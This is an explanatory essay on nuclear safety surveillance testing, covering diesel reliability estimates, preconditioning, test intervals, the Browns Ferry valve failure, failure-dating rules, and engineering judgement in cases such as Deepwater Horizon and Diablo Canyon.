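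Plants then estimate how much their repairs have helped. In NUMARC's example, a plant has had five failures in 100 demands. Engineers score each repair from 0 to 0.9 for how confident they are that it will prevent a repeat, and subtract that fraction of the failure from the total. The five failures fall to 3.35, and the estimated reliability rises from 95% to 96.65% before the diesel is tested again. This meets a target of 95% but not 97.5%. NUMARC warns that plants must not use the estimate to predict reliability. The warning is right because the scores are only the engineers' opinion of their own repairs.

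A plant that has reached both of the longer triggers may also have to show by testing that a particular diesel has recovered. If that diesel has failed three or more times in its last 20 demands, staff watch the next five demands closely. If it fails again, it must pass seven tests in a row, at least a day and at most a week apart. These tests are good at catching a diesel that is still badly broken but often miss one that is merely below standard. A diesel that works half the time would pass all seven less than 1% of the time, while one that is 90% reliable would pass them all about 48% of the time.

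NUMARC's scheme had no legal force when the industry drafted it. The NRC's commissioners rejected a plan to impose diesel reliability requirements through a generic letter, and in 1991 the agency's staff were seeking approval to propose amending the station blackout rule instead.

The NRC is revising Regulatory Guide 1.9, its guide on testing emergency generators, last updated in March 2007. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), a notice of 2 June, invited comments until 2 July on a replacement, DG-1477. The draft endorses, with some additions and clarifications, a 2024 standard for the design, qualification and testing of standby diesels and a 2019 standard for combustion turbines, and gives guidance on other kinds of emergency generator. Plants generally would not have to comply with the new guide. The diesel standard is mainly for new facilities and upgrades, but according to IEC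 (2024), existing facilities can adopt it voluntarily.

The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* describes the draft's testing considerations as "consistent with current practices". The agency still expects the revision to make diesels more reliable, because it incorporates operating experience and lessons from recent licence reviews. The gain is probably small for a plant that already follows current practice. Applicants who want to use turbines or other sources have more to gain, since the 2007 edition endorsed only a diesel standard.

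### Testing until it passes

All of these calculations depend on a complete record of the results. Suppose a worn relay makes a diesel fail half of its starts. If the crew may try up to five times and record only the final result, the diesel will pass about 97% of the time. A good diesel, which fails 5% of its starts, will pass almost every time. On a first attempt, the good diesel is nearly twice as likely to pass as the faulty one, so the result is some evidence of which one the plant has. With up to five attempts, the good diesel is only about 3% more likely to pass, so a recorded pass is almost no evidence that the plant has the good one.

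In an emergency, the diesel may not get five attempts, or may not get them within the time the accident analysis allows. The NRC therefore expects staff to find and correct the cause of a failed test before they continue testing. Repeating the test until the result is acceptable does not show that the equipment is operable. A repeat is legitimate after a repair because it then shows whether the repair worked. NUMARC excludes exploratory runs during a repair, and the successful test that follows it, from the reliability count. Otherwise, a plant could lower its failure rate by adding a series of easy passes after each failure.

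The NRC notes that repeated testing may also amount to "preconditioning", which means changing the equipment's condition before or during a test so that it performs better than it otherwise would. For example, a valve that tends to stick after standing still for a month will probably pass a timed test in the afternoon if a technician opened and closed it that morning. But that test doesn't show how the valve would have performed in an emergency before the technician moved it.

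Exercising a valve before its monthly test may free the stem and make the valve more likely to work afterwards, but the test then can't show whether the valve would have worked during the previous month. If this happens before every test, the valve can be stuck for part of every month while its record shows no failures. Engineers who use that record to estimate the failure rate, λ, will get a figure close to zero. They may then decide that the valve is reliable enough to test less often, which would let it stay stuck for longer. Plants can avoid this by treating the valve's first movement as the test and recording the result.

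Warming and lubricating a large diesel before a monthly test protects it from damage, but the engine may have to start cold in an emergency. NUMARC also lets plants bring the diesel up to speed and load in the monthly test at the gentler rate the manufacturer recommends. These tests are still good evidence that the engine starts and runs, but weaker evidence that it could do so as quickly as an emergency requires.

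### The harm that tests do

Manufacturers recommend gentle tests because starting and loading a diesel stresses its parts mechanically and thermally, and every test causes some wear. These precautions can also do damage, as in one of NUMARC's examples, where a manufacturer advises running the engine at low speed to warm and lubricate it before loading. After several months, staff notice that the cylinders are unusually hot during this warm-up. They discover that the low speed is fouling the fuel injectors and change the procedure to a higher speed.

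Engineers sometimes disagree about how harsh a test should be. When the NRC was preparing the 2007 edition of its guide, NEI objected that routine tests under "worst-case" conditions could damage the diesels over time and would bring no added benefit. The NRC rejected the objection, according to its *Staff Responses to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1172*. Both sides had a point, since a harsh test shortens the machine's life but can reveal weaknesses that a gentle one would miss.

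Tests can also leave equipment in the wrong state. A technician who closes a valve to run a test may forget to reopen it, which disables the system until somebody notices. If this happens after one test in 200, and the mistake goes unnoticed until the next test, it adds 0.005 to the average probability of failure on demand. Testing more often doesn't reduce that figure, because each test is another chance to make the same mistake. The NRC therefore wants staff to check, after a test, at least the parts of the system they altered.

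Then there is the time when the equipment is out of service for the test itself. The NRC accepts this because most tests take only a small part of the outage time that the licence allows, and it considers the added assurance worth more than the temporary loss of protection. This is reasonable at sensible intervals, but it would not be true of very frequent tests. If a test disables the equipment for d hours, the average probability of failure on demand becomes approximately

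λτ/2 + d/τ

Testing less often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when τ = √(2d/λ). For the valve with two failures per million hours and perfect test coverage, if each test disables it for four hours, the ideal interval is 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, and the total is 0.004. The total is about 0.006 with monthly tests, 0.009 with yearly tests and 0.024 with weekly tests, so yearly testing is better than weekly testing even before accounting for wear. NUMARC likewise describes a desirable range of test intervals for diesels, because very frequent tests cause failures and keep the machine out of service.

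Nguyen and Kitzmiller, who worked for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, give examples of test intervals ranging from 12 hours, for checking the water level in a tank, to 10 years, for checking that containment spray nozzles are clear. They explain how plants can use risk models to justify longer intervals, which save money, reduce workers' exposure to radiation and shorten the time equipment spends out of service. A plant that has adopted the programme can change most of its intervals without asking the NRC each time.

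Under this method, analysts estimate how much a longer interval would raise the frequency of core damage and of large, early releases of radioactive material. They then repeat the calculation with the equipment's failure probability tripled, in case it is less reliable than they thought. One example concerns valves that add a chemical to the containment spray to help it remove radioactive iodine from the air after an accident. The plant wanted to test them every 36 months instead of every 18. The analysts concluded that the change would affect neither measure, because the additive does not prevent core damage or alter whether a release counts as large. But the λτ/2 formula implies that the valves would be twice as likely to be stuck when an accident occurred. If they were stuck, the spray would remove less iodine, an effect that neither measure includes.

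## Tests that miss the failure, and dating a failure found late

A surveillance test is valid if it measures the safety function itself, or a proxy that cannot appear normal once the function is lost. The function of a reactor's cooling water valve, for example, is to let water through. Most tests instead measure the movement of the stem, the rod that raises and lowers the part blocking the pipe. Stem movement is good evidence that water would flow, but only while the stem is still attached to that part.

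Repeating an invalid test doesn't make it valid. A hundred passes would show that the motor and stem are reliable, but not whether the stem is still attached. This is one reason the NRC prefers realistic tests. A plant that uses a substitute test has to show that the test would fail whenever the function did, and that differences in pressure, temperature or flow would not change the result.

### The valve at Browns Ferry

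The Browns Ferry plant belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. Each of its three reactors has two loops of pumps and pipes that can inject cooling water after an accident and also remove leftover heat after an ordinary shutdown. Each loop has a 24-inch motor-driven injection valve that normally stays open.

TVA's *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2010-003, Revision 2* (2012) explains how one of these valves, in Loop II of Unit 1, failed. To close the valve, the stem pushes a heavy disc down into its seat. To open it, the stem lifts a collar screwed into the back of the disc, so only opening depends on the screw threads. The manufacturer had made this collar's threads too small in the late 1960s. TVA concluded that tests of a neighbouring valve had trapped high-pressure water above the disc, which caused the collar to tear out of the disc when the motor pulled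 on the stem to open the valve. Later tests did not detect the failure.

The motor still moved the stem, and the control room lights still showed "open". TVA told the NRC, in written answers collected in Guthrie (2011), *Submittal of Reference Documents Related to EA-11-018*, that staff timed the valve every quarter from October 2006 to August 2010 and that it always took between 33.1 and 33.9 seconds. Staff also watched the stem move at least once every two years. About 16 quarterly passes in a row would normally support a failure probability below 17% at 95% confidence, but these passes supported that bound only for the motor and stem.

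The tests may also have worsened the failure, because each closing stroke pushed the stem down onto the loose disc and could wedge the disc into the seat. TVA calculated that this effect levelled off after about four strokes.

Once per operating cycle, the plant did run a test with real flow. Staff sent at least 9,000 gallons a minute through the injection valve to reach and pass through a check valve further along the same pipe. They couldn't do this while the reactor was running because, by TVA's figures, the pump could produce only about 370 pounds per square inch, against a normal reactor pressure of about 1,030. The plant could therefore observe the injection valve passing water only during shutdowns, although it tested the stand-in every three months.

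The last confirmed flow through the valve ended on 13 March 2009, when operators finished cooling the reactor during a refuelling outage and closed the valve. On 23 October 2010, at the start of the next outage, they started a Loop II pump and saw no flow, although the lights showed the valve was open. They stopped the pump after 110 seconds and soon were using Loop I to cool the reactor instead. When staff took the valve apart, they needed hydraulic jacks and heat to free the disc.

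### Two clues in 2008

On 31 October 2008, technicians recorded the current that the valve's motor drew as it opened. A motor usually works harder for a moment to pull a disc out of its seat, which produces a peak in the current. This peak appeared for the matching valve in Loop I but not for the Loop II valve.

Staff accepted the result. The procedure asked them to verify that the data were acceptable, but TVA explained that this meant only checking that they had recorded the data successfully. The procedure gave no criteria for deciding whether the trace showed a healthy valve.

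A missing peak was weak evidence on its own, because an intact disc can come free without one if friction at the seat is low. One of the matching valves in Unit 3 showed a peak in only four of its seven tests between 1998 and 2010, yet inspectors found it intact. Judging by that valve's record, a missing peak would appear in about 43% of tests on an intact valve and in nearly every test on a separated one, making it only about 2.3 times as likely if the disc had come off. The other four valves of this type did show the peak, which made its absence in Loop II more suspicious. Even weak evidence was a good reason to check again, and a procedure with clear criteria could have required that without declaring the valve failed.

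The second clue came on 11 November 2008, when staff tried to vent the valve through a small pipe on its body. They expected a steady stream of water and got about two cups. They assumed debris had blocked the vent, because the Loop I vent had failed in the same way a month earlier and Unit 1 had stood idle for years before its restart. They then used ultrasound to check that the main pipe was full.

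TVA argued that nobody could reasonably have suspected a loose disc, especially since water flowed through the valve three days later. This is fairly persuasive for the vent result alone, because the Loop I valve later proved to be intact. But the vent result was the second odd result from the same valve in 11 days, and the plant had already had this kind of failure in 1974, when vibration broke the small welds on a matching valve in Unit 2 and its disc unscrewed and stuck in the seat.

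### Why the valve escaped stricter tests

The NRC's Generic Letter 89-10 called for a stricter programme to show that motor-operated valves could operate under design conditions. Plants could leave out valves that did not have to change position in an accident or under the emergency procedures. TVA classed the injection valves as "passive" because they were normally open, the position needed for injecting water. It left the valves in Units 2 and 3 out of the programme in 1997, with the NRC's acceptance, and those in Unit 1 in 2004.

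In August 2011, the NRC's *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* rejected this classification. TVA's emergency instructions required operators to close the valves to send water to cool the containment, so the valves had to move. TVA had also classed them as active in a separate testing programme. TVA initially defended leaving them out of the stricter programme, but by 2012 it listed the misclassification as a root cause of the failure to detect the loose disc.

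The "passive" label was also misleading for injection. Staff closed and reopened the valve in every quarterly test, so the plant relied on it to reopen each time, even if it would not have to move in an accident.

Under the stricter programme, staff would have measured the force on the stem after replacing it in 2006. TVA also said they would have repeated the test at each refuelling outage until they established a trend. These tests would probably have exposed the separation earlier, although a neighbouring valve in the programme was scheduled for testing every ten years.

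### Would the loose disc have lifted?

TVA accepted that it had violated its technical specifications but argued that the broken valve would still have worked in an emergency. Its consultant, Performance Improvement International, proposed that pressure pulses from the running pump would shake the disc and reduce the friction holding it, so that water would push it out of the seat within seven minutes. Operators could run the pump without flow for up to seven and a half minutes, which would have been long enough. On the day of the failure they stopped it after 110 seconds, which was too soon to test the theory.

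The consultant built a mock-up at a university laboratory, and TVA claimed 99.7% confidence in the result. In three vibration tests, friction fell by an average of 26.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.11 percentage points. The disc needed a reduction of 18.2%. The usual test statistic is

t = (26.3 − 18.2) / (1.11 / √3) ≈ 12.6

With only three tests, a value this high has a probability of about 0.3% if the true average reduction is just 18.2%.

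The arithmetic is correct for the average result of repeated tests on the mock-up, but it doesn't establish whether the mock-up behaved like the real valve. The seven-minute claim also depended on two tests with a different disc, so the evidence for the timing was even weaker than the evidence for the friction.

The NRC's *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding* (2011) listed differences between the mock-up and the plant that TVA had not accounted for:

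- The parts of the mock-up were not all built to the same scale, but TVA applied its timing directly to the full-size valve.
- Air hammers shook the metal directly, whereas a pump would send pressure pulses through water.
- Artificial scratches stood in for corrosion, and nobody had shown that they affected friction in the same way.
- The tests did not consider whether temperature differences might have made the disc grip the seat more tightly.

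TVA disputed the last point, citing pipe temperatures that were mostly below 100°F. But the list still illustrates what a plant has to establish when it tests outside real conditions. Each difference could change how long the disc took to come free, and more runs on the same mock-up would not have resolved any of them.

Evidence from real valves was scarce. The NRC noted that the discs that stuck in 1974 and 2010 had not come free while the system was running, although the 2010 run lasted less than two minutes. TVA offered a case from the San Onofre plant in California in the late 1980s, where flow stopped and then resumed after a few minutes, and staff later found a separated disc. The account came from the consultant's Dr Chong Chiu, who had worked at the plant. San Onofre had apparently never reported the event to the industry.

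Browns Ferry staff had also disturbed their best evidence. After the failed attempt to start cooling, they operated the valve at least four more times, which could have driven the disc further into the seat. They did not measure the force it took to remove the disc either, so nobody could tell how firmly it had been stuck when the operators needed the valve.

### The red finding and the disputed test code

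In May 2011, the NRC issued a red finding, its most serious rating for a safety problem found by inspectors. The main reason was the risk of fire. Loop I and other systems could have cooled the reactor in most accidents, but the plant's plan for fires in the Loop I areas relied on Loop II.

TVA wanted the NRC to use a more qualitative method, under which TVA rated the risk as very low. It argued that the NRC's calculation ignored other ways to cool the reactor. The NRC repeated the calculation, giving credit for actions operators might improvise without written procedures. The estimated risk fell by a factor of about eight, but it was still above 1 in 10,000, and the finding stayed red.

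TVA also denied fault, arguing that it could not reasonably have known about the undersized threads. The NRC focused instead on why the tests had not revealed the separation. The test code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers required staff to check locally, at least every two years, that a valve's remote indicator was accurate. "Where practicable", they should also use other indications, such as flow, to verify the position of the part that blocks the pipe. The NRC concluded that TVA had breached the code by checking only the lights and the stem.

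TVA had a good reply. A formal interpretation of the code from 1998 had answered "No" to the question of whether the code required these additional indications if they were practicable. The NRC had also changed its guidance from saying that plants "must" use them for such valves to saying that they "should".

After TVA appealed, the NRC conceded in August 2011 that the code needed clarification because of "the diversity of views among NRC staff and industry experts". It kept the red finding for the broader reason that TVA's programmes had failed to ensure that the valve could do its job, citing the missing criteria for the 2008 trace and the wrong classification of the valve. This reason was stronger because it did not depend on the disputed passage. Even if TVA had read the code correctly, its stem tests could not show that water would flow.

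TVA found the five matching valves intact. It strengthened their joints, added all six valves to the stricter programme and clarified the criteria for judging a trace.

### When did the failure begin?

A failure found late raises the question of past operability, meaning whether the equipment could have done its job at some earlier time. If it could not, a routine repair can become a violation. Browns Ferry's licence allowed seven days to repair Loop II before the operators had to begin shutting the reactor down. When they discovered the failure in 2010, the reactor was already shutting down, and within an hour it reached a state in which that limit no longer applied. They had complied with the limit as counted from discovery, but the valve had failed much earlier.

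The NRC's *Event Reporting Guidelines* (NUREG-1022) cover both situations. The current edition dates from 2013, with supplements from 2014 and 2024. A plant must report equipment that was inoperable for longer than its licence allowed, even if staff fixed it as soon as they found the problem. If a test done on time reveals a fault, the NRC tells the plant to assume that the fault began when the test found it, unless there is "firm evidence" that it began earlier. This evidence can come from the equipment's history or the cause of the failure.

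If equipment fails a late test, the plant must assume that the fault began when the test was due, unless there is firm evidence of another date. Without this rule, a plant could make a failure look shorter by postponing the test. If the equipment passes, the plant does not have to report the delay.

The NRC's examples illustrate what counts as firm evidence. In one, a monthly test finds a broken component. A review shows that workers assembled it wrongly 30 days earlier and that the test after their work could not have revealed the mistake, so the component was inoperable for the full 30 days. In another, a plant takes a sample from an air filter, and the laboratory reports 20 days later that the sample failed. The filter was inoperable for at least those 20 days, because the fault was already present in the sample. If several safety valves fail in the same way during one round of tests,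 the plant should investigate whether the problem developed gradually, since the valves are unlikely to have all failed that day.

The rule spares plants from speculating about the past, but they can't use it to delay acting on a failure. The NRC's *Technical Specification Interpretation and Operability Determination* (2012), a guide for inspectors, describes a test at San Onofre in which a control rod assembly did not move. Operators suspended the test and investigated for about five hours before confirming that the control system was at fault and the assembly was not stuck. The NRC still criticised them for not treating the test as failed while they investigated. The staff at Browns Ferry had relied on past experience when they blamed a blocked vent, and nobody checked whether the disc was loose.

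A plant also cannot avoid reporting by arguing that inoperable equipment might have worked anyway. The NRC rejected this argument when it revised its guidelines in 2013, because there is no longer a reasonable expectation that inoperable equipment can do its job.

### Discovery or the last good test?

The NRC counted the violation at Browns Ferry from 13 March 2009 to 23 October 2010, which was 589 days when only seven were allowed. TVA applied an earlier edition of NUREG-1022 and kept the discovery date as the official event date, but it reported that violations had "most likely occurred since March 13, 2009".

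TVA believed that the disc had separated before November 2008. It cited the missing peak in the motor current and signs that the broken welds had spent a long time in oxygenated water. An early date implied a longer failure, but it also helped TVA's defence. If the disc was already loose in 2008, water must have lifted it when the system ran in March 2009, which suggested that water could lift it again.

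In May 2011, the NRC said that it could not determine with any certainty when the disc had separated, and that it could have happened at any time since June 2006. It called the 2008 trace ambiguous because another valve, known to be intact, had produced a similar one. In August, it said that the same trace provided evidence of separation and that a fuller review would probably have led TVA to find the problem sooner. These statements are compatible because a trace can justify opening a valve without proving when it broke.

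The NRC therefore had no firm evidence of when the disc came off, and its notice used the last day anyone had confirmed flow as the start date. Using that date is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the discovery rule. It made little difference to whether there had been a violation, because a failure that began even two weeks before discovery would have exceeded the limit. TVA did not contest the violation.

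For routine failures, the choice of rule matters much more. Suppose equipment with a seven-day repair limit is tested every 30 days and is equally likely to fail on any day. When a test finds a failure, there is a 77% chance that it began more than seven days earlier. With quarterly tests, the chance is about 92%. Under the discovery rule, the plant would normally report none of these cases.

The discovery rule therefore underestimates how long such failures last, by half the test interval on average. Assuming that every failure began just after the last good test would overestimate their duration by the same amount. That assumption would also be wrong for failures caused by the shock of starting, which begin during the test.

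The NRC uses the discovery rule to avoid reports of routine failures that plants find and fix on time. This is reasonable for deciding what to report, because whoever sets a test interval already accepts that some failures will stay hidden for part of it. But engineers who estimate risk should not treat the discovery date as the start of the failure. The rule also gives plants a reason not to investigate thoroughly, since they may find the firm evidence that makes a failure reportable. Assuming that the failure began right after the last successful test would reverse this incentive, because plants would benefit from finding evidence of a later date.

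However, that assumption holds only if the "good" test was valid. The injection valve at Browns Ferry passed its last recorded stroke test in August 2010, about two months before its failure was discovered, but the last confirmed flow through it was 19 months before the discovery.

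## When engineering judgement may replace or overrule a test

Engineering judgement means reaching a conclusion from knowledge and experience when no direct test or approved calculation settles the matter. Staff at Browns Ferry used it when they blamed debris for the trickle from their valve's vent. Plants need it because some tests are impossible while the reactor is running and others, like the valve's stroke test, measure the wrong thing. But people can also use it to explain away a result they don't want.

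### What the NRC accepts as evidence

An operability determination may draw on analysis, tests, operating experience and engineering judgement. The NRC doesn't rank these, but its requirements for analysis are the most detailed. Tests should be realistic, and operating experience should come from similar equipment. Engineering judgement has no separate standard but, like any other basis, must provide reasonable assurance.

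The NRC mentions a few specific uses of engineering judgement. Engineers may use it to decide whether a safety system needs a particular support system. They may also use it when somebody finds a possible defect in a pipe between scheduled inspections, unless the engineering code explicitly settles the question.

Engineers may overrule a passed test whenever they have good reason to, but they may dispute a failed one only after operators have declared the equipment inoperable. The plant therefore can't keep relying on a pump that failed its test while engineers look for reasons to dispute the result.

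### An overdue test and a test in January

Lochbaum (2013), who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, gives an example of each kind of decision in *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)*. In the first, a plant discovers it has missed a six-monthly test that it cannot run while the reactor is operating. The equipment has always passed with ample margin, and there is no reason to suspect it would fail now. He considers this enough to justify keeping the reactor running.

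The margin matters more here than the number of passes. Suppose a valve must close within 10 seconds and took between 6.0 and 6.4 seconds in its last eight tests. Eight passes alone would show only that the failure probability is below about 31%, at 95% confidence. But to fail by gradual wear, the valve would have to slow by more than 3.6 seconds in a few months, after varying by only 0.4 seconds in four years. This argument doesn't cover sudden breakage, and it assumes that the test was valid. Steady stroke times don't prove that it was, since the failed valve at Browns Ferry also had very steady times because its motor was working perfectly.

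In Lochbaum's other example, workers test an impaired cooler for an emergency diesel generator's room. They test it in January, when it is 18°F outside and the equipment in the room is not running. The room stays a degree or two below the limit, so the cooler passes. Lochbaum argues that the plant should not rely on this result.

Cold weather alone might be excusable, since the NRC lets plants take the season into account. The idle equipment is the more serious problem, because in an emergency the diesel would run and heat the room, even in January. A margin of one or two degrees leaves almost no allowance for that heat. Engineers can see that the pass is worthless without another test, by comparing the test conditions with those in the accident.

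### Calculations that differ from the licence

Engineers often support a determination with a different calculation method or computer code from the one used to design the plant. The NRC treats this as a form of engineering judgement and permits it while a repair or other correction is pending. If a regulation or licence condition names a method for a particular purpose, the analysis must still comply with that requirement.

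The substitute method must suit the equipment and model the effect of the fault. Its results must be in the same terms as the licence's limits, so a plant can't compare one measure of radiation dose with a limit written in another. NRC approval of the method for a similar plant isn't enough. The plant must also control the software under its quality-assurance programme and have qualified people available to check the results.

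The NRC accepts "best estimate" methods, which are meant to predict what would actually happen instead of using pessimistic assumptions throughout. These methods may predict better performance than the equipment can deliver, so the NRC wants plants to benchmark them by comparing their results with those of the method in the licensing basis.

Suppose the method in a plant's licence predicts that a healthy system would deliver 560 gallons of water a minute, and a newer code predicts 600. Workers then find a fault, and the newer code predicts that the faulty system would deliver 515, against a requirement of 500. The system seems to pass by 15 gallons a minute, but that margin is smaller than the 40-gallon difference between the two methods. The engineers have to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that the licence's method assumed rougher pipes than the plant has. If they can't, the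 system may pass only because the method changed.

For some equipment, the NRC also temporarily accepts a less demanding criterion. Engineers assessing a damaged pipe support may calculate whether the pipe would hold together even if it bent permanently. They may also use a seismic margin assessment, which estimates how much shaking equipment can survive beyond the earthquake it was designed for. In both cases, the plant must eventually comply with its licence again.

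### Temporary measures that support a judgement

A plant can strengthen its case with a compensatory measure. Such a measure may keep equipment operable, restore it, or monitor a problem so that staff can act before the equipment becomes inoperable. The NRC wants these measures to be simple, documented and undemanding for operators, and it restricts the use of manual actions in place of automatic ones.

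The measure needs its own evidence. If plant staff put portable fans in a room with a weak cooler, they have to know that the fans move enough air and would still have power if the plant lost its outside supply. NRC inspectors check that such measures are in place and work as intended, and that staff have considered whether other faults could defeat them. A federal rule on plant changes, 10 CFR 50.59, may also require NRC approval for a temporary change such as adding the fans.

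Monitoring is especially useful because it can prove a judgement wrong. Suppose engineers believe that a pump can tolerate a seal leak of up to five gallons an hour, and that its current leak of one gallon an hour is stable. Operators can test the second belief by measuring the leak every shift, and can declare the pump inoperable if the leak reaches three gallons an hour.

### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

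On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, was preparing to seal BP's Macondo well and leave it. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out. To check the cement, the crew ran a negative-pressure test, replacing some of the heavy drilling mud with seawater to lower the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. The crew then bleeds off the remaining pressure, which will not return if the cement is sound, so a return of pressure probably means that fluid is leaking in.

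The pressure in the drill pipe came back each time the crew bled it off, and it reached about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew then repeated the test on the kill line, a separate pipe between the rig and the wellhead. Nothing flowed from the kill line for 30 minutes, and the crew accepted that result as a pass, although the drill pipe still read 1,400.

BP's account of these events changed. According to a congressional memo quoted in emptywheel's *BP fixed a negative pressure test before the well blew* (2010), a BP executive first said he believed the well blew out moments after the second test. BP's lawyers later said that there had been more tests, and that company officials decided at 8:00 p.m. that the results justified going ahead. The rig exploded less than two hours later, and 11 people died.

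The explanation for the drill pipe reading was a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above a closed rubber seal supposedly pressed down on the seal and squeezed the fluid beneath it. But both pipes led to the space below the seal, so the squeeze should have raised the pressure in both, and it rose only in the drill pipe. A flexing seal can also displace only a little fluid, so the pressure should have faded as the crew bled it off, but it did not.

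A leak in the well combined with a blocked kill line would explain both readings. Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* reports that the presidential commission investigating the disaster thought spacer, a fluid pumped between the mud and the seawater, may have clogged the kill line. The commission also found that the pressure data showed fluids flowing in from the rock, and it called the failure to conduct and interpret the test properly a major contributing factor. The National Academies likewise traced the accident to the decision to proceed despite repeated tests that indicated failed cement.

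Lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling published their own findings in the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, a summary by his law firm, Bartlit Beck, states that BP's well site leaders accepted "facially implausible explanations" for the results. Less than a week after the blowout, one of them was still telling senior engineers that he believed in the bladder effect, and a BP vice president replied with a string of question marks.

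No regulation or industry standard set out how to run the test or what counted as a pass. Browns Ferry's procedure similarly gave no criteria for judging the trace of the valve's motor current. Under the NRC's rule for unexplained test data, the crew would have had to attribute the 1,400 reading to the well until they could show otherwise. Instead, when two readings contradicted each other, they relied on the one that let the work continue.

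### The earthquake dispute at Diablo Canyon

The argument over the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, on the California coast, was much more evenly balanced. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had to show that equipment would survive the strongest earthquake the site was likely to experience, known as the safe shutdown earthquake. The plant's safety report put this at 0.4 g, or 40% of the acceleration due to gravity. During construction, oil company geologists discovered the Hosgri fault a few miles offshore, so PG&E prepared a separate evaluation for an earthquake of 0.75 g on that fault.

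PG&E used less conservative methods for the Hosgri evaluation. *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer* (2015) lists a reduction of about 20% in the acceleration applied to structures, a higher assumed damping (how much energy the plant absorbs) and relaxed code requirements for the strength of materials. As a result, predicted stresses were often lower for the larger earthquake. At the frequencies that matter most for the reactor's pressure boundary, Peck's figures for the shaking of the steam generators are about 5.5 g for the 0.4 g safe shutdown earthquake and 2.8 g for the 0.75 g Hosgri earthquake. The safe shutdown method therefore predicted roughly 3.7 times as much shaking per unit of ground motion. This ratio is approximate because the two earthquakes also differ in their mix of frequencies.

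In November 2008, PG&E told the NRC about a previously unknown fault about a mile offshore, later named the Shoreline fault. By January 2011, PG&E had concluded that this fault and two others nearby could each shake the plant much harder than the safe shutdown earthquake. Michael Peck, then the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant, put the excess at about 70% in a 2012 objection. The NRC's chairman later sent the objection to a member of Congress (Macfarlane, 2014).

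PG&E at first declined to make an operability determination. When it made one in June 2011, it declared all the equipment operable because the new ground motions were below those of the Hosgri evaluation. NRC inspection staff accepted this as an initial basis for reasonable assurance. Peck disagreed, and in July 2013 he filed a formal dissent, which the NRC calls a *Differing Professional Opinion*. In it, he recommended shutting down the reactors until PG&E could show that the equipment would work or the NRC granted an exemption.

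In an email released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, Peck wrote that he had assumed all the seismic evaluations were correct. He objected that PG&E had compared ground motions without comparing the methods used to calculate the resulting stress on equipment. He argued that the company had not done enough benchmarking to show that the Hosgri method did not over-predict performance.

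Peck also pointed out that the safe shutdown earthquake evaluation had to combine the forces from a reactor accident with those from the shaking, whereas the Hosgri evaluation left the accident forces out. A component could therefore pass the Hosgri evaluation without proof that it could do its whole job. Parts of the reactor coolant boundary also had to meet the engineering code's limits, which the NRC treats as the minimum for operability. Peck said PG&E had not shown that these parts would meet the limits under the stronger shaking.

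The NRC staff answered that the Shoreline fault would shake the plant no harder than levels for which they already had reasonable assurance of its safety. The agency rejected Peck's dissent in May 2014 and his appeal in September. Its report concluded that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method" for the new information, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Can Take the Shakes, Say New Reports* (2014). Peck told the paper that he had "apparently" misapplied the rules but was not completely convinced that the NRC was right. In New Times' *Solid Ground*, he complained that the NRC had not addressed the issues. The NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017) records that the agency later denied a petition about the same faults from the campaign group Friends of the Earth.

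Part of the dispute is about what "over-predict" means. Peck took it to rule out any substitute method that gives a more favourable result than the one in the licence. That would make the permission to use best-estimate methods nearly useless, because they usually give more favourable results than pessimistic methods. It seems more reasonable to read "over-predict" as predicting better performance than the equipment would really deliver, and to use the benchmark to find where the extra margin comes from. This reading favours the NRC, but PG&E would still have to explain the differences.

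The NRC had supported part of Peck's case. In August 2011 it concluded that PG&E had to assess the new information against all the earthquakes in the plant's design basis, and that comparing it with the Hosgri evaluation alone was not enough. PG&E revised its determination that October, but according to Peck it changed only the format.

The NRC had more reason to accept the Hosgri method for a limited time than permanently. In October 2011 PG&E applied to make the Hosgri earthquake its safe shutdown earthquake. According to Peck, NRC technical staff concluded that the method did not meet the requirements, and the agency let PG&E withdraw the application. It then told the company to add the Shoreline fault to its safety report as a lesser case of the Hosgri earthquake. If Peck's account is right, a substitute method became part of the permanent solution without the review that a licence amendment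 would have required. Friends of the Earth's *Petitioner's Filing of the Underlying Decision from Which the Petition Arises* (2014) challenged the revised safety report in court because the revision was made without a licence amendment.

None of this shows that the plant would have failed in an earthquake. Peck wrote that "inoperable" did not necessarily mean unsafe. The NRC's view that the equipment would survive is plausible, since PG&E had already evaluated the plant for stronger shaking. Peck's case is better on the narrower point that comparing ground motions could not establish operability for every function in the licence.

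### How accurate is expert judgement?

In the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the actual height, but none of the ranges did. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers believed, and their errors had been independent, all seven would have missed less than 1% of the time.

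The errors probably weren't independent, because all seven were judging the same embankment with similar theories. One unexpected patch of clay could have made all seven wrong. Little can be inferred from the result about how often nuclear engineers misjudge a pump. But it suggests that experts can be too sure of their margins, and that agreement between experts with the same training is weaker evidence than it looks.

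Operability determinations are sometimes wrong too. Lochbaum describes a case at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in which NRC inspectors found that the owner's determination for one reactor was wrong and that the problem also affected the other two. Plants could measure how accurate their determinations are by comparing each one with what workers find when they later open the machine.

### Separating sound judgement from a convenient explanation

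A judgement is more credible if it relies on a mechanism engineers already understand. Damping is a well-established effect, so the Hosgri method had a physical basis even if PG&E had not justified every number. The bladder effect was much more doubtful. A familiar mechanism isn't enough, however. Debris does block vents, but the staff at Browns Ferry had not shown that it had blocked theirs.

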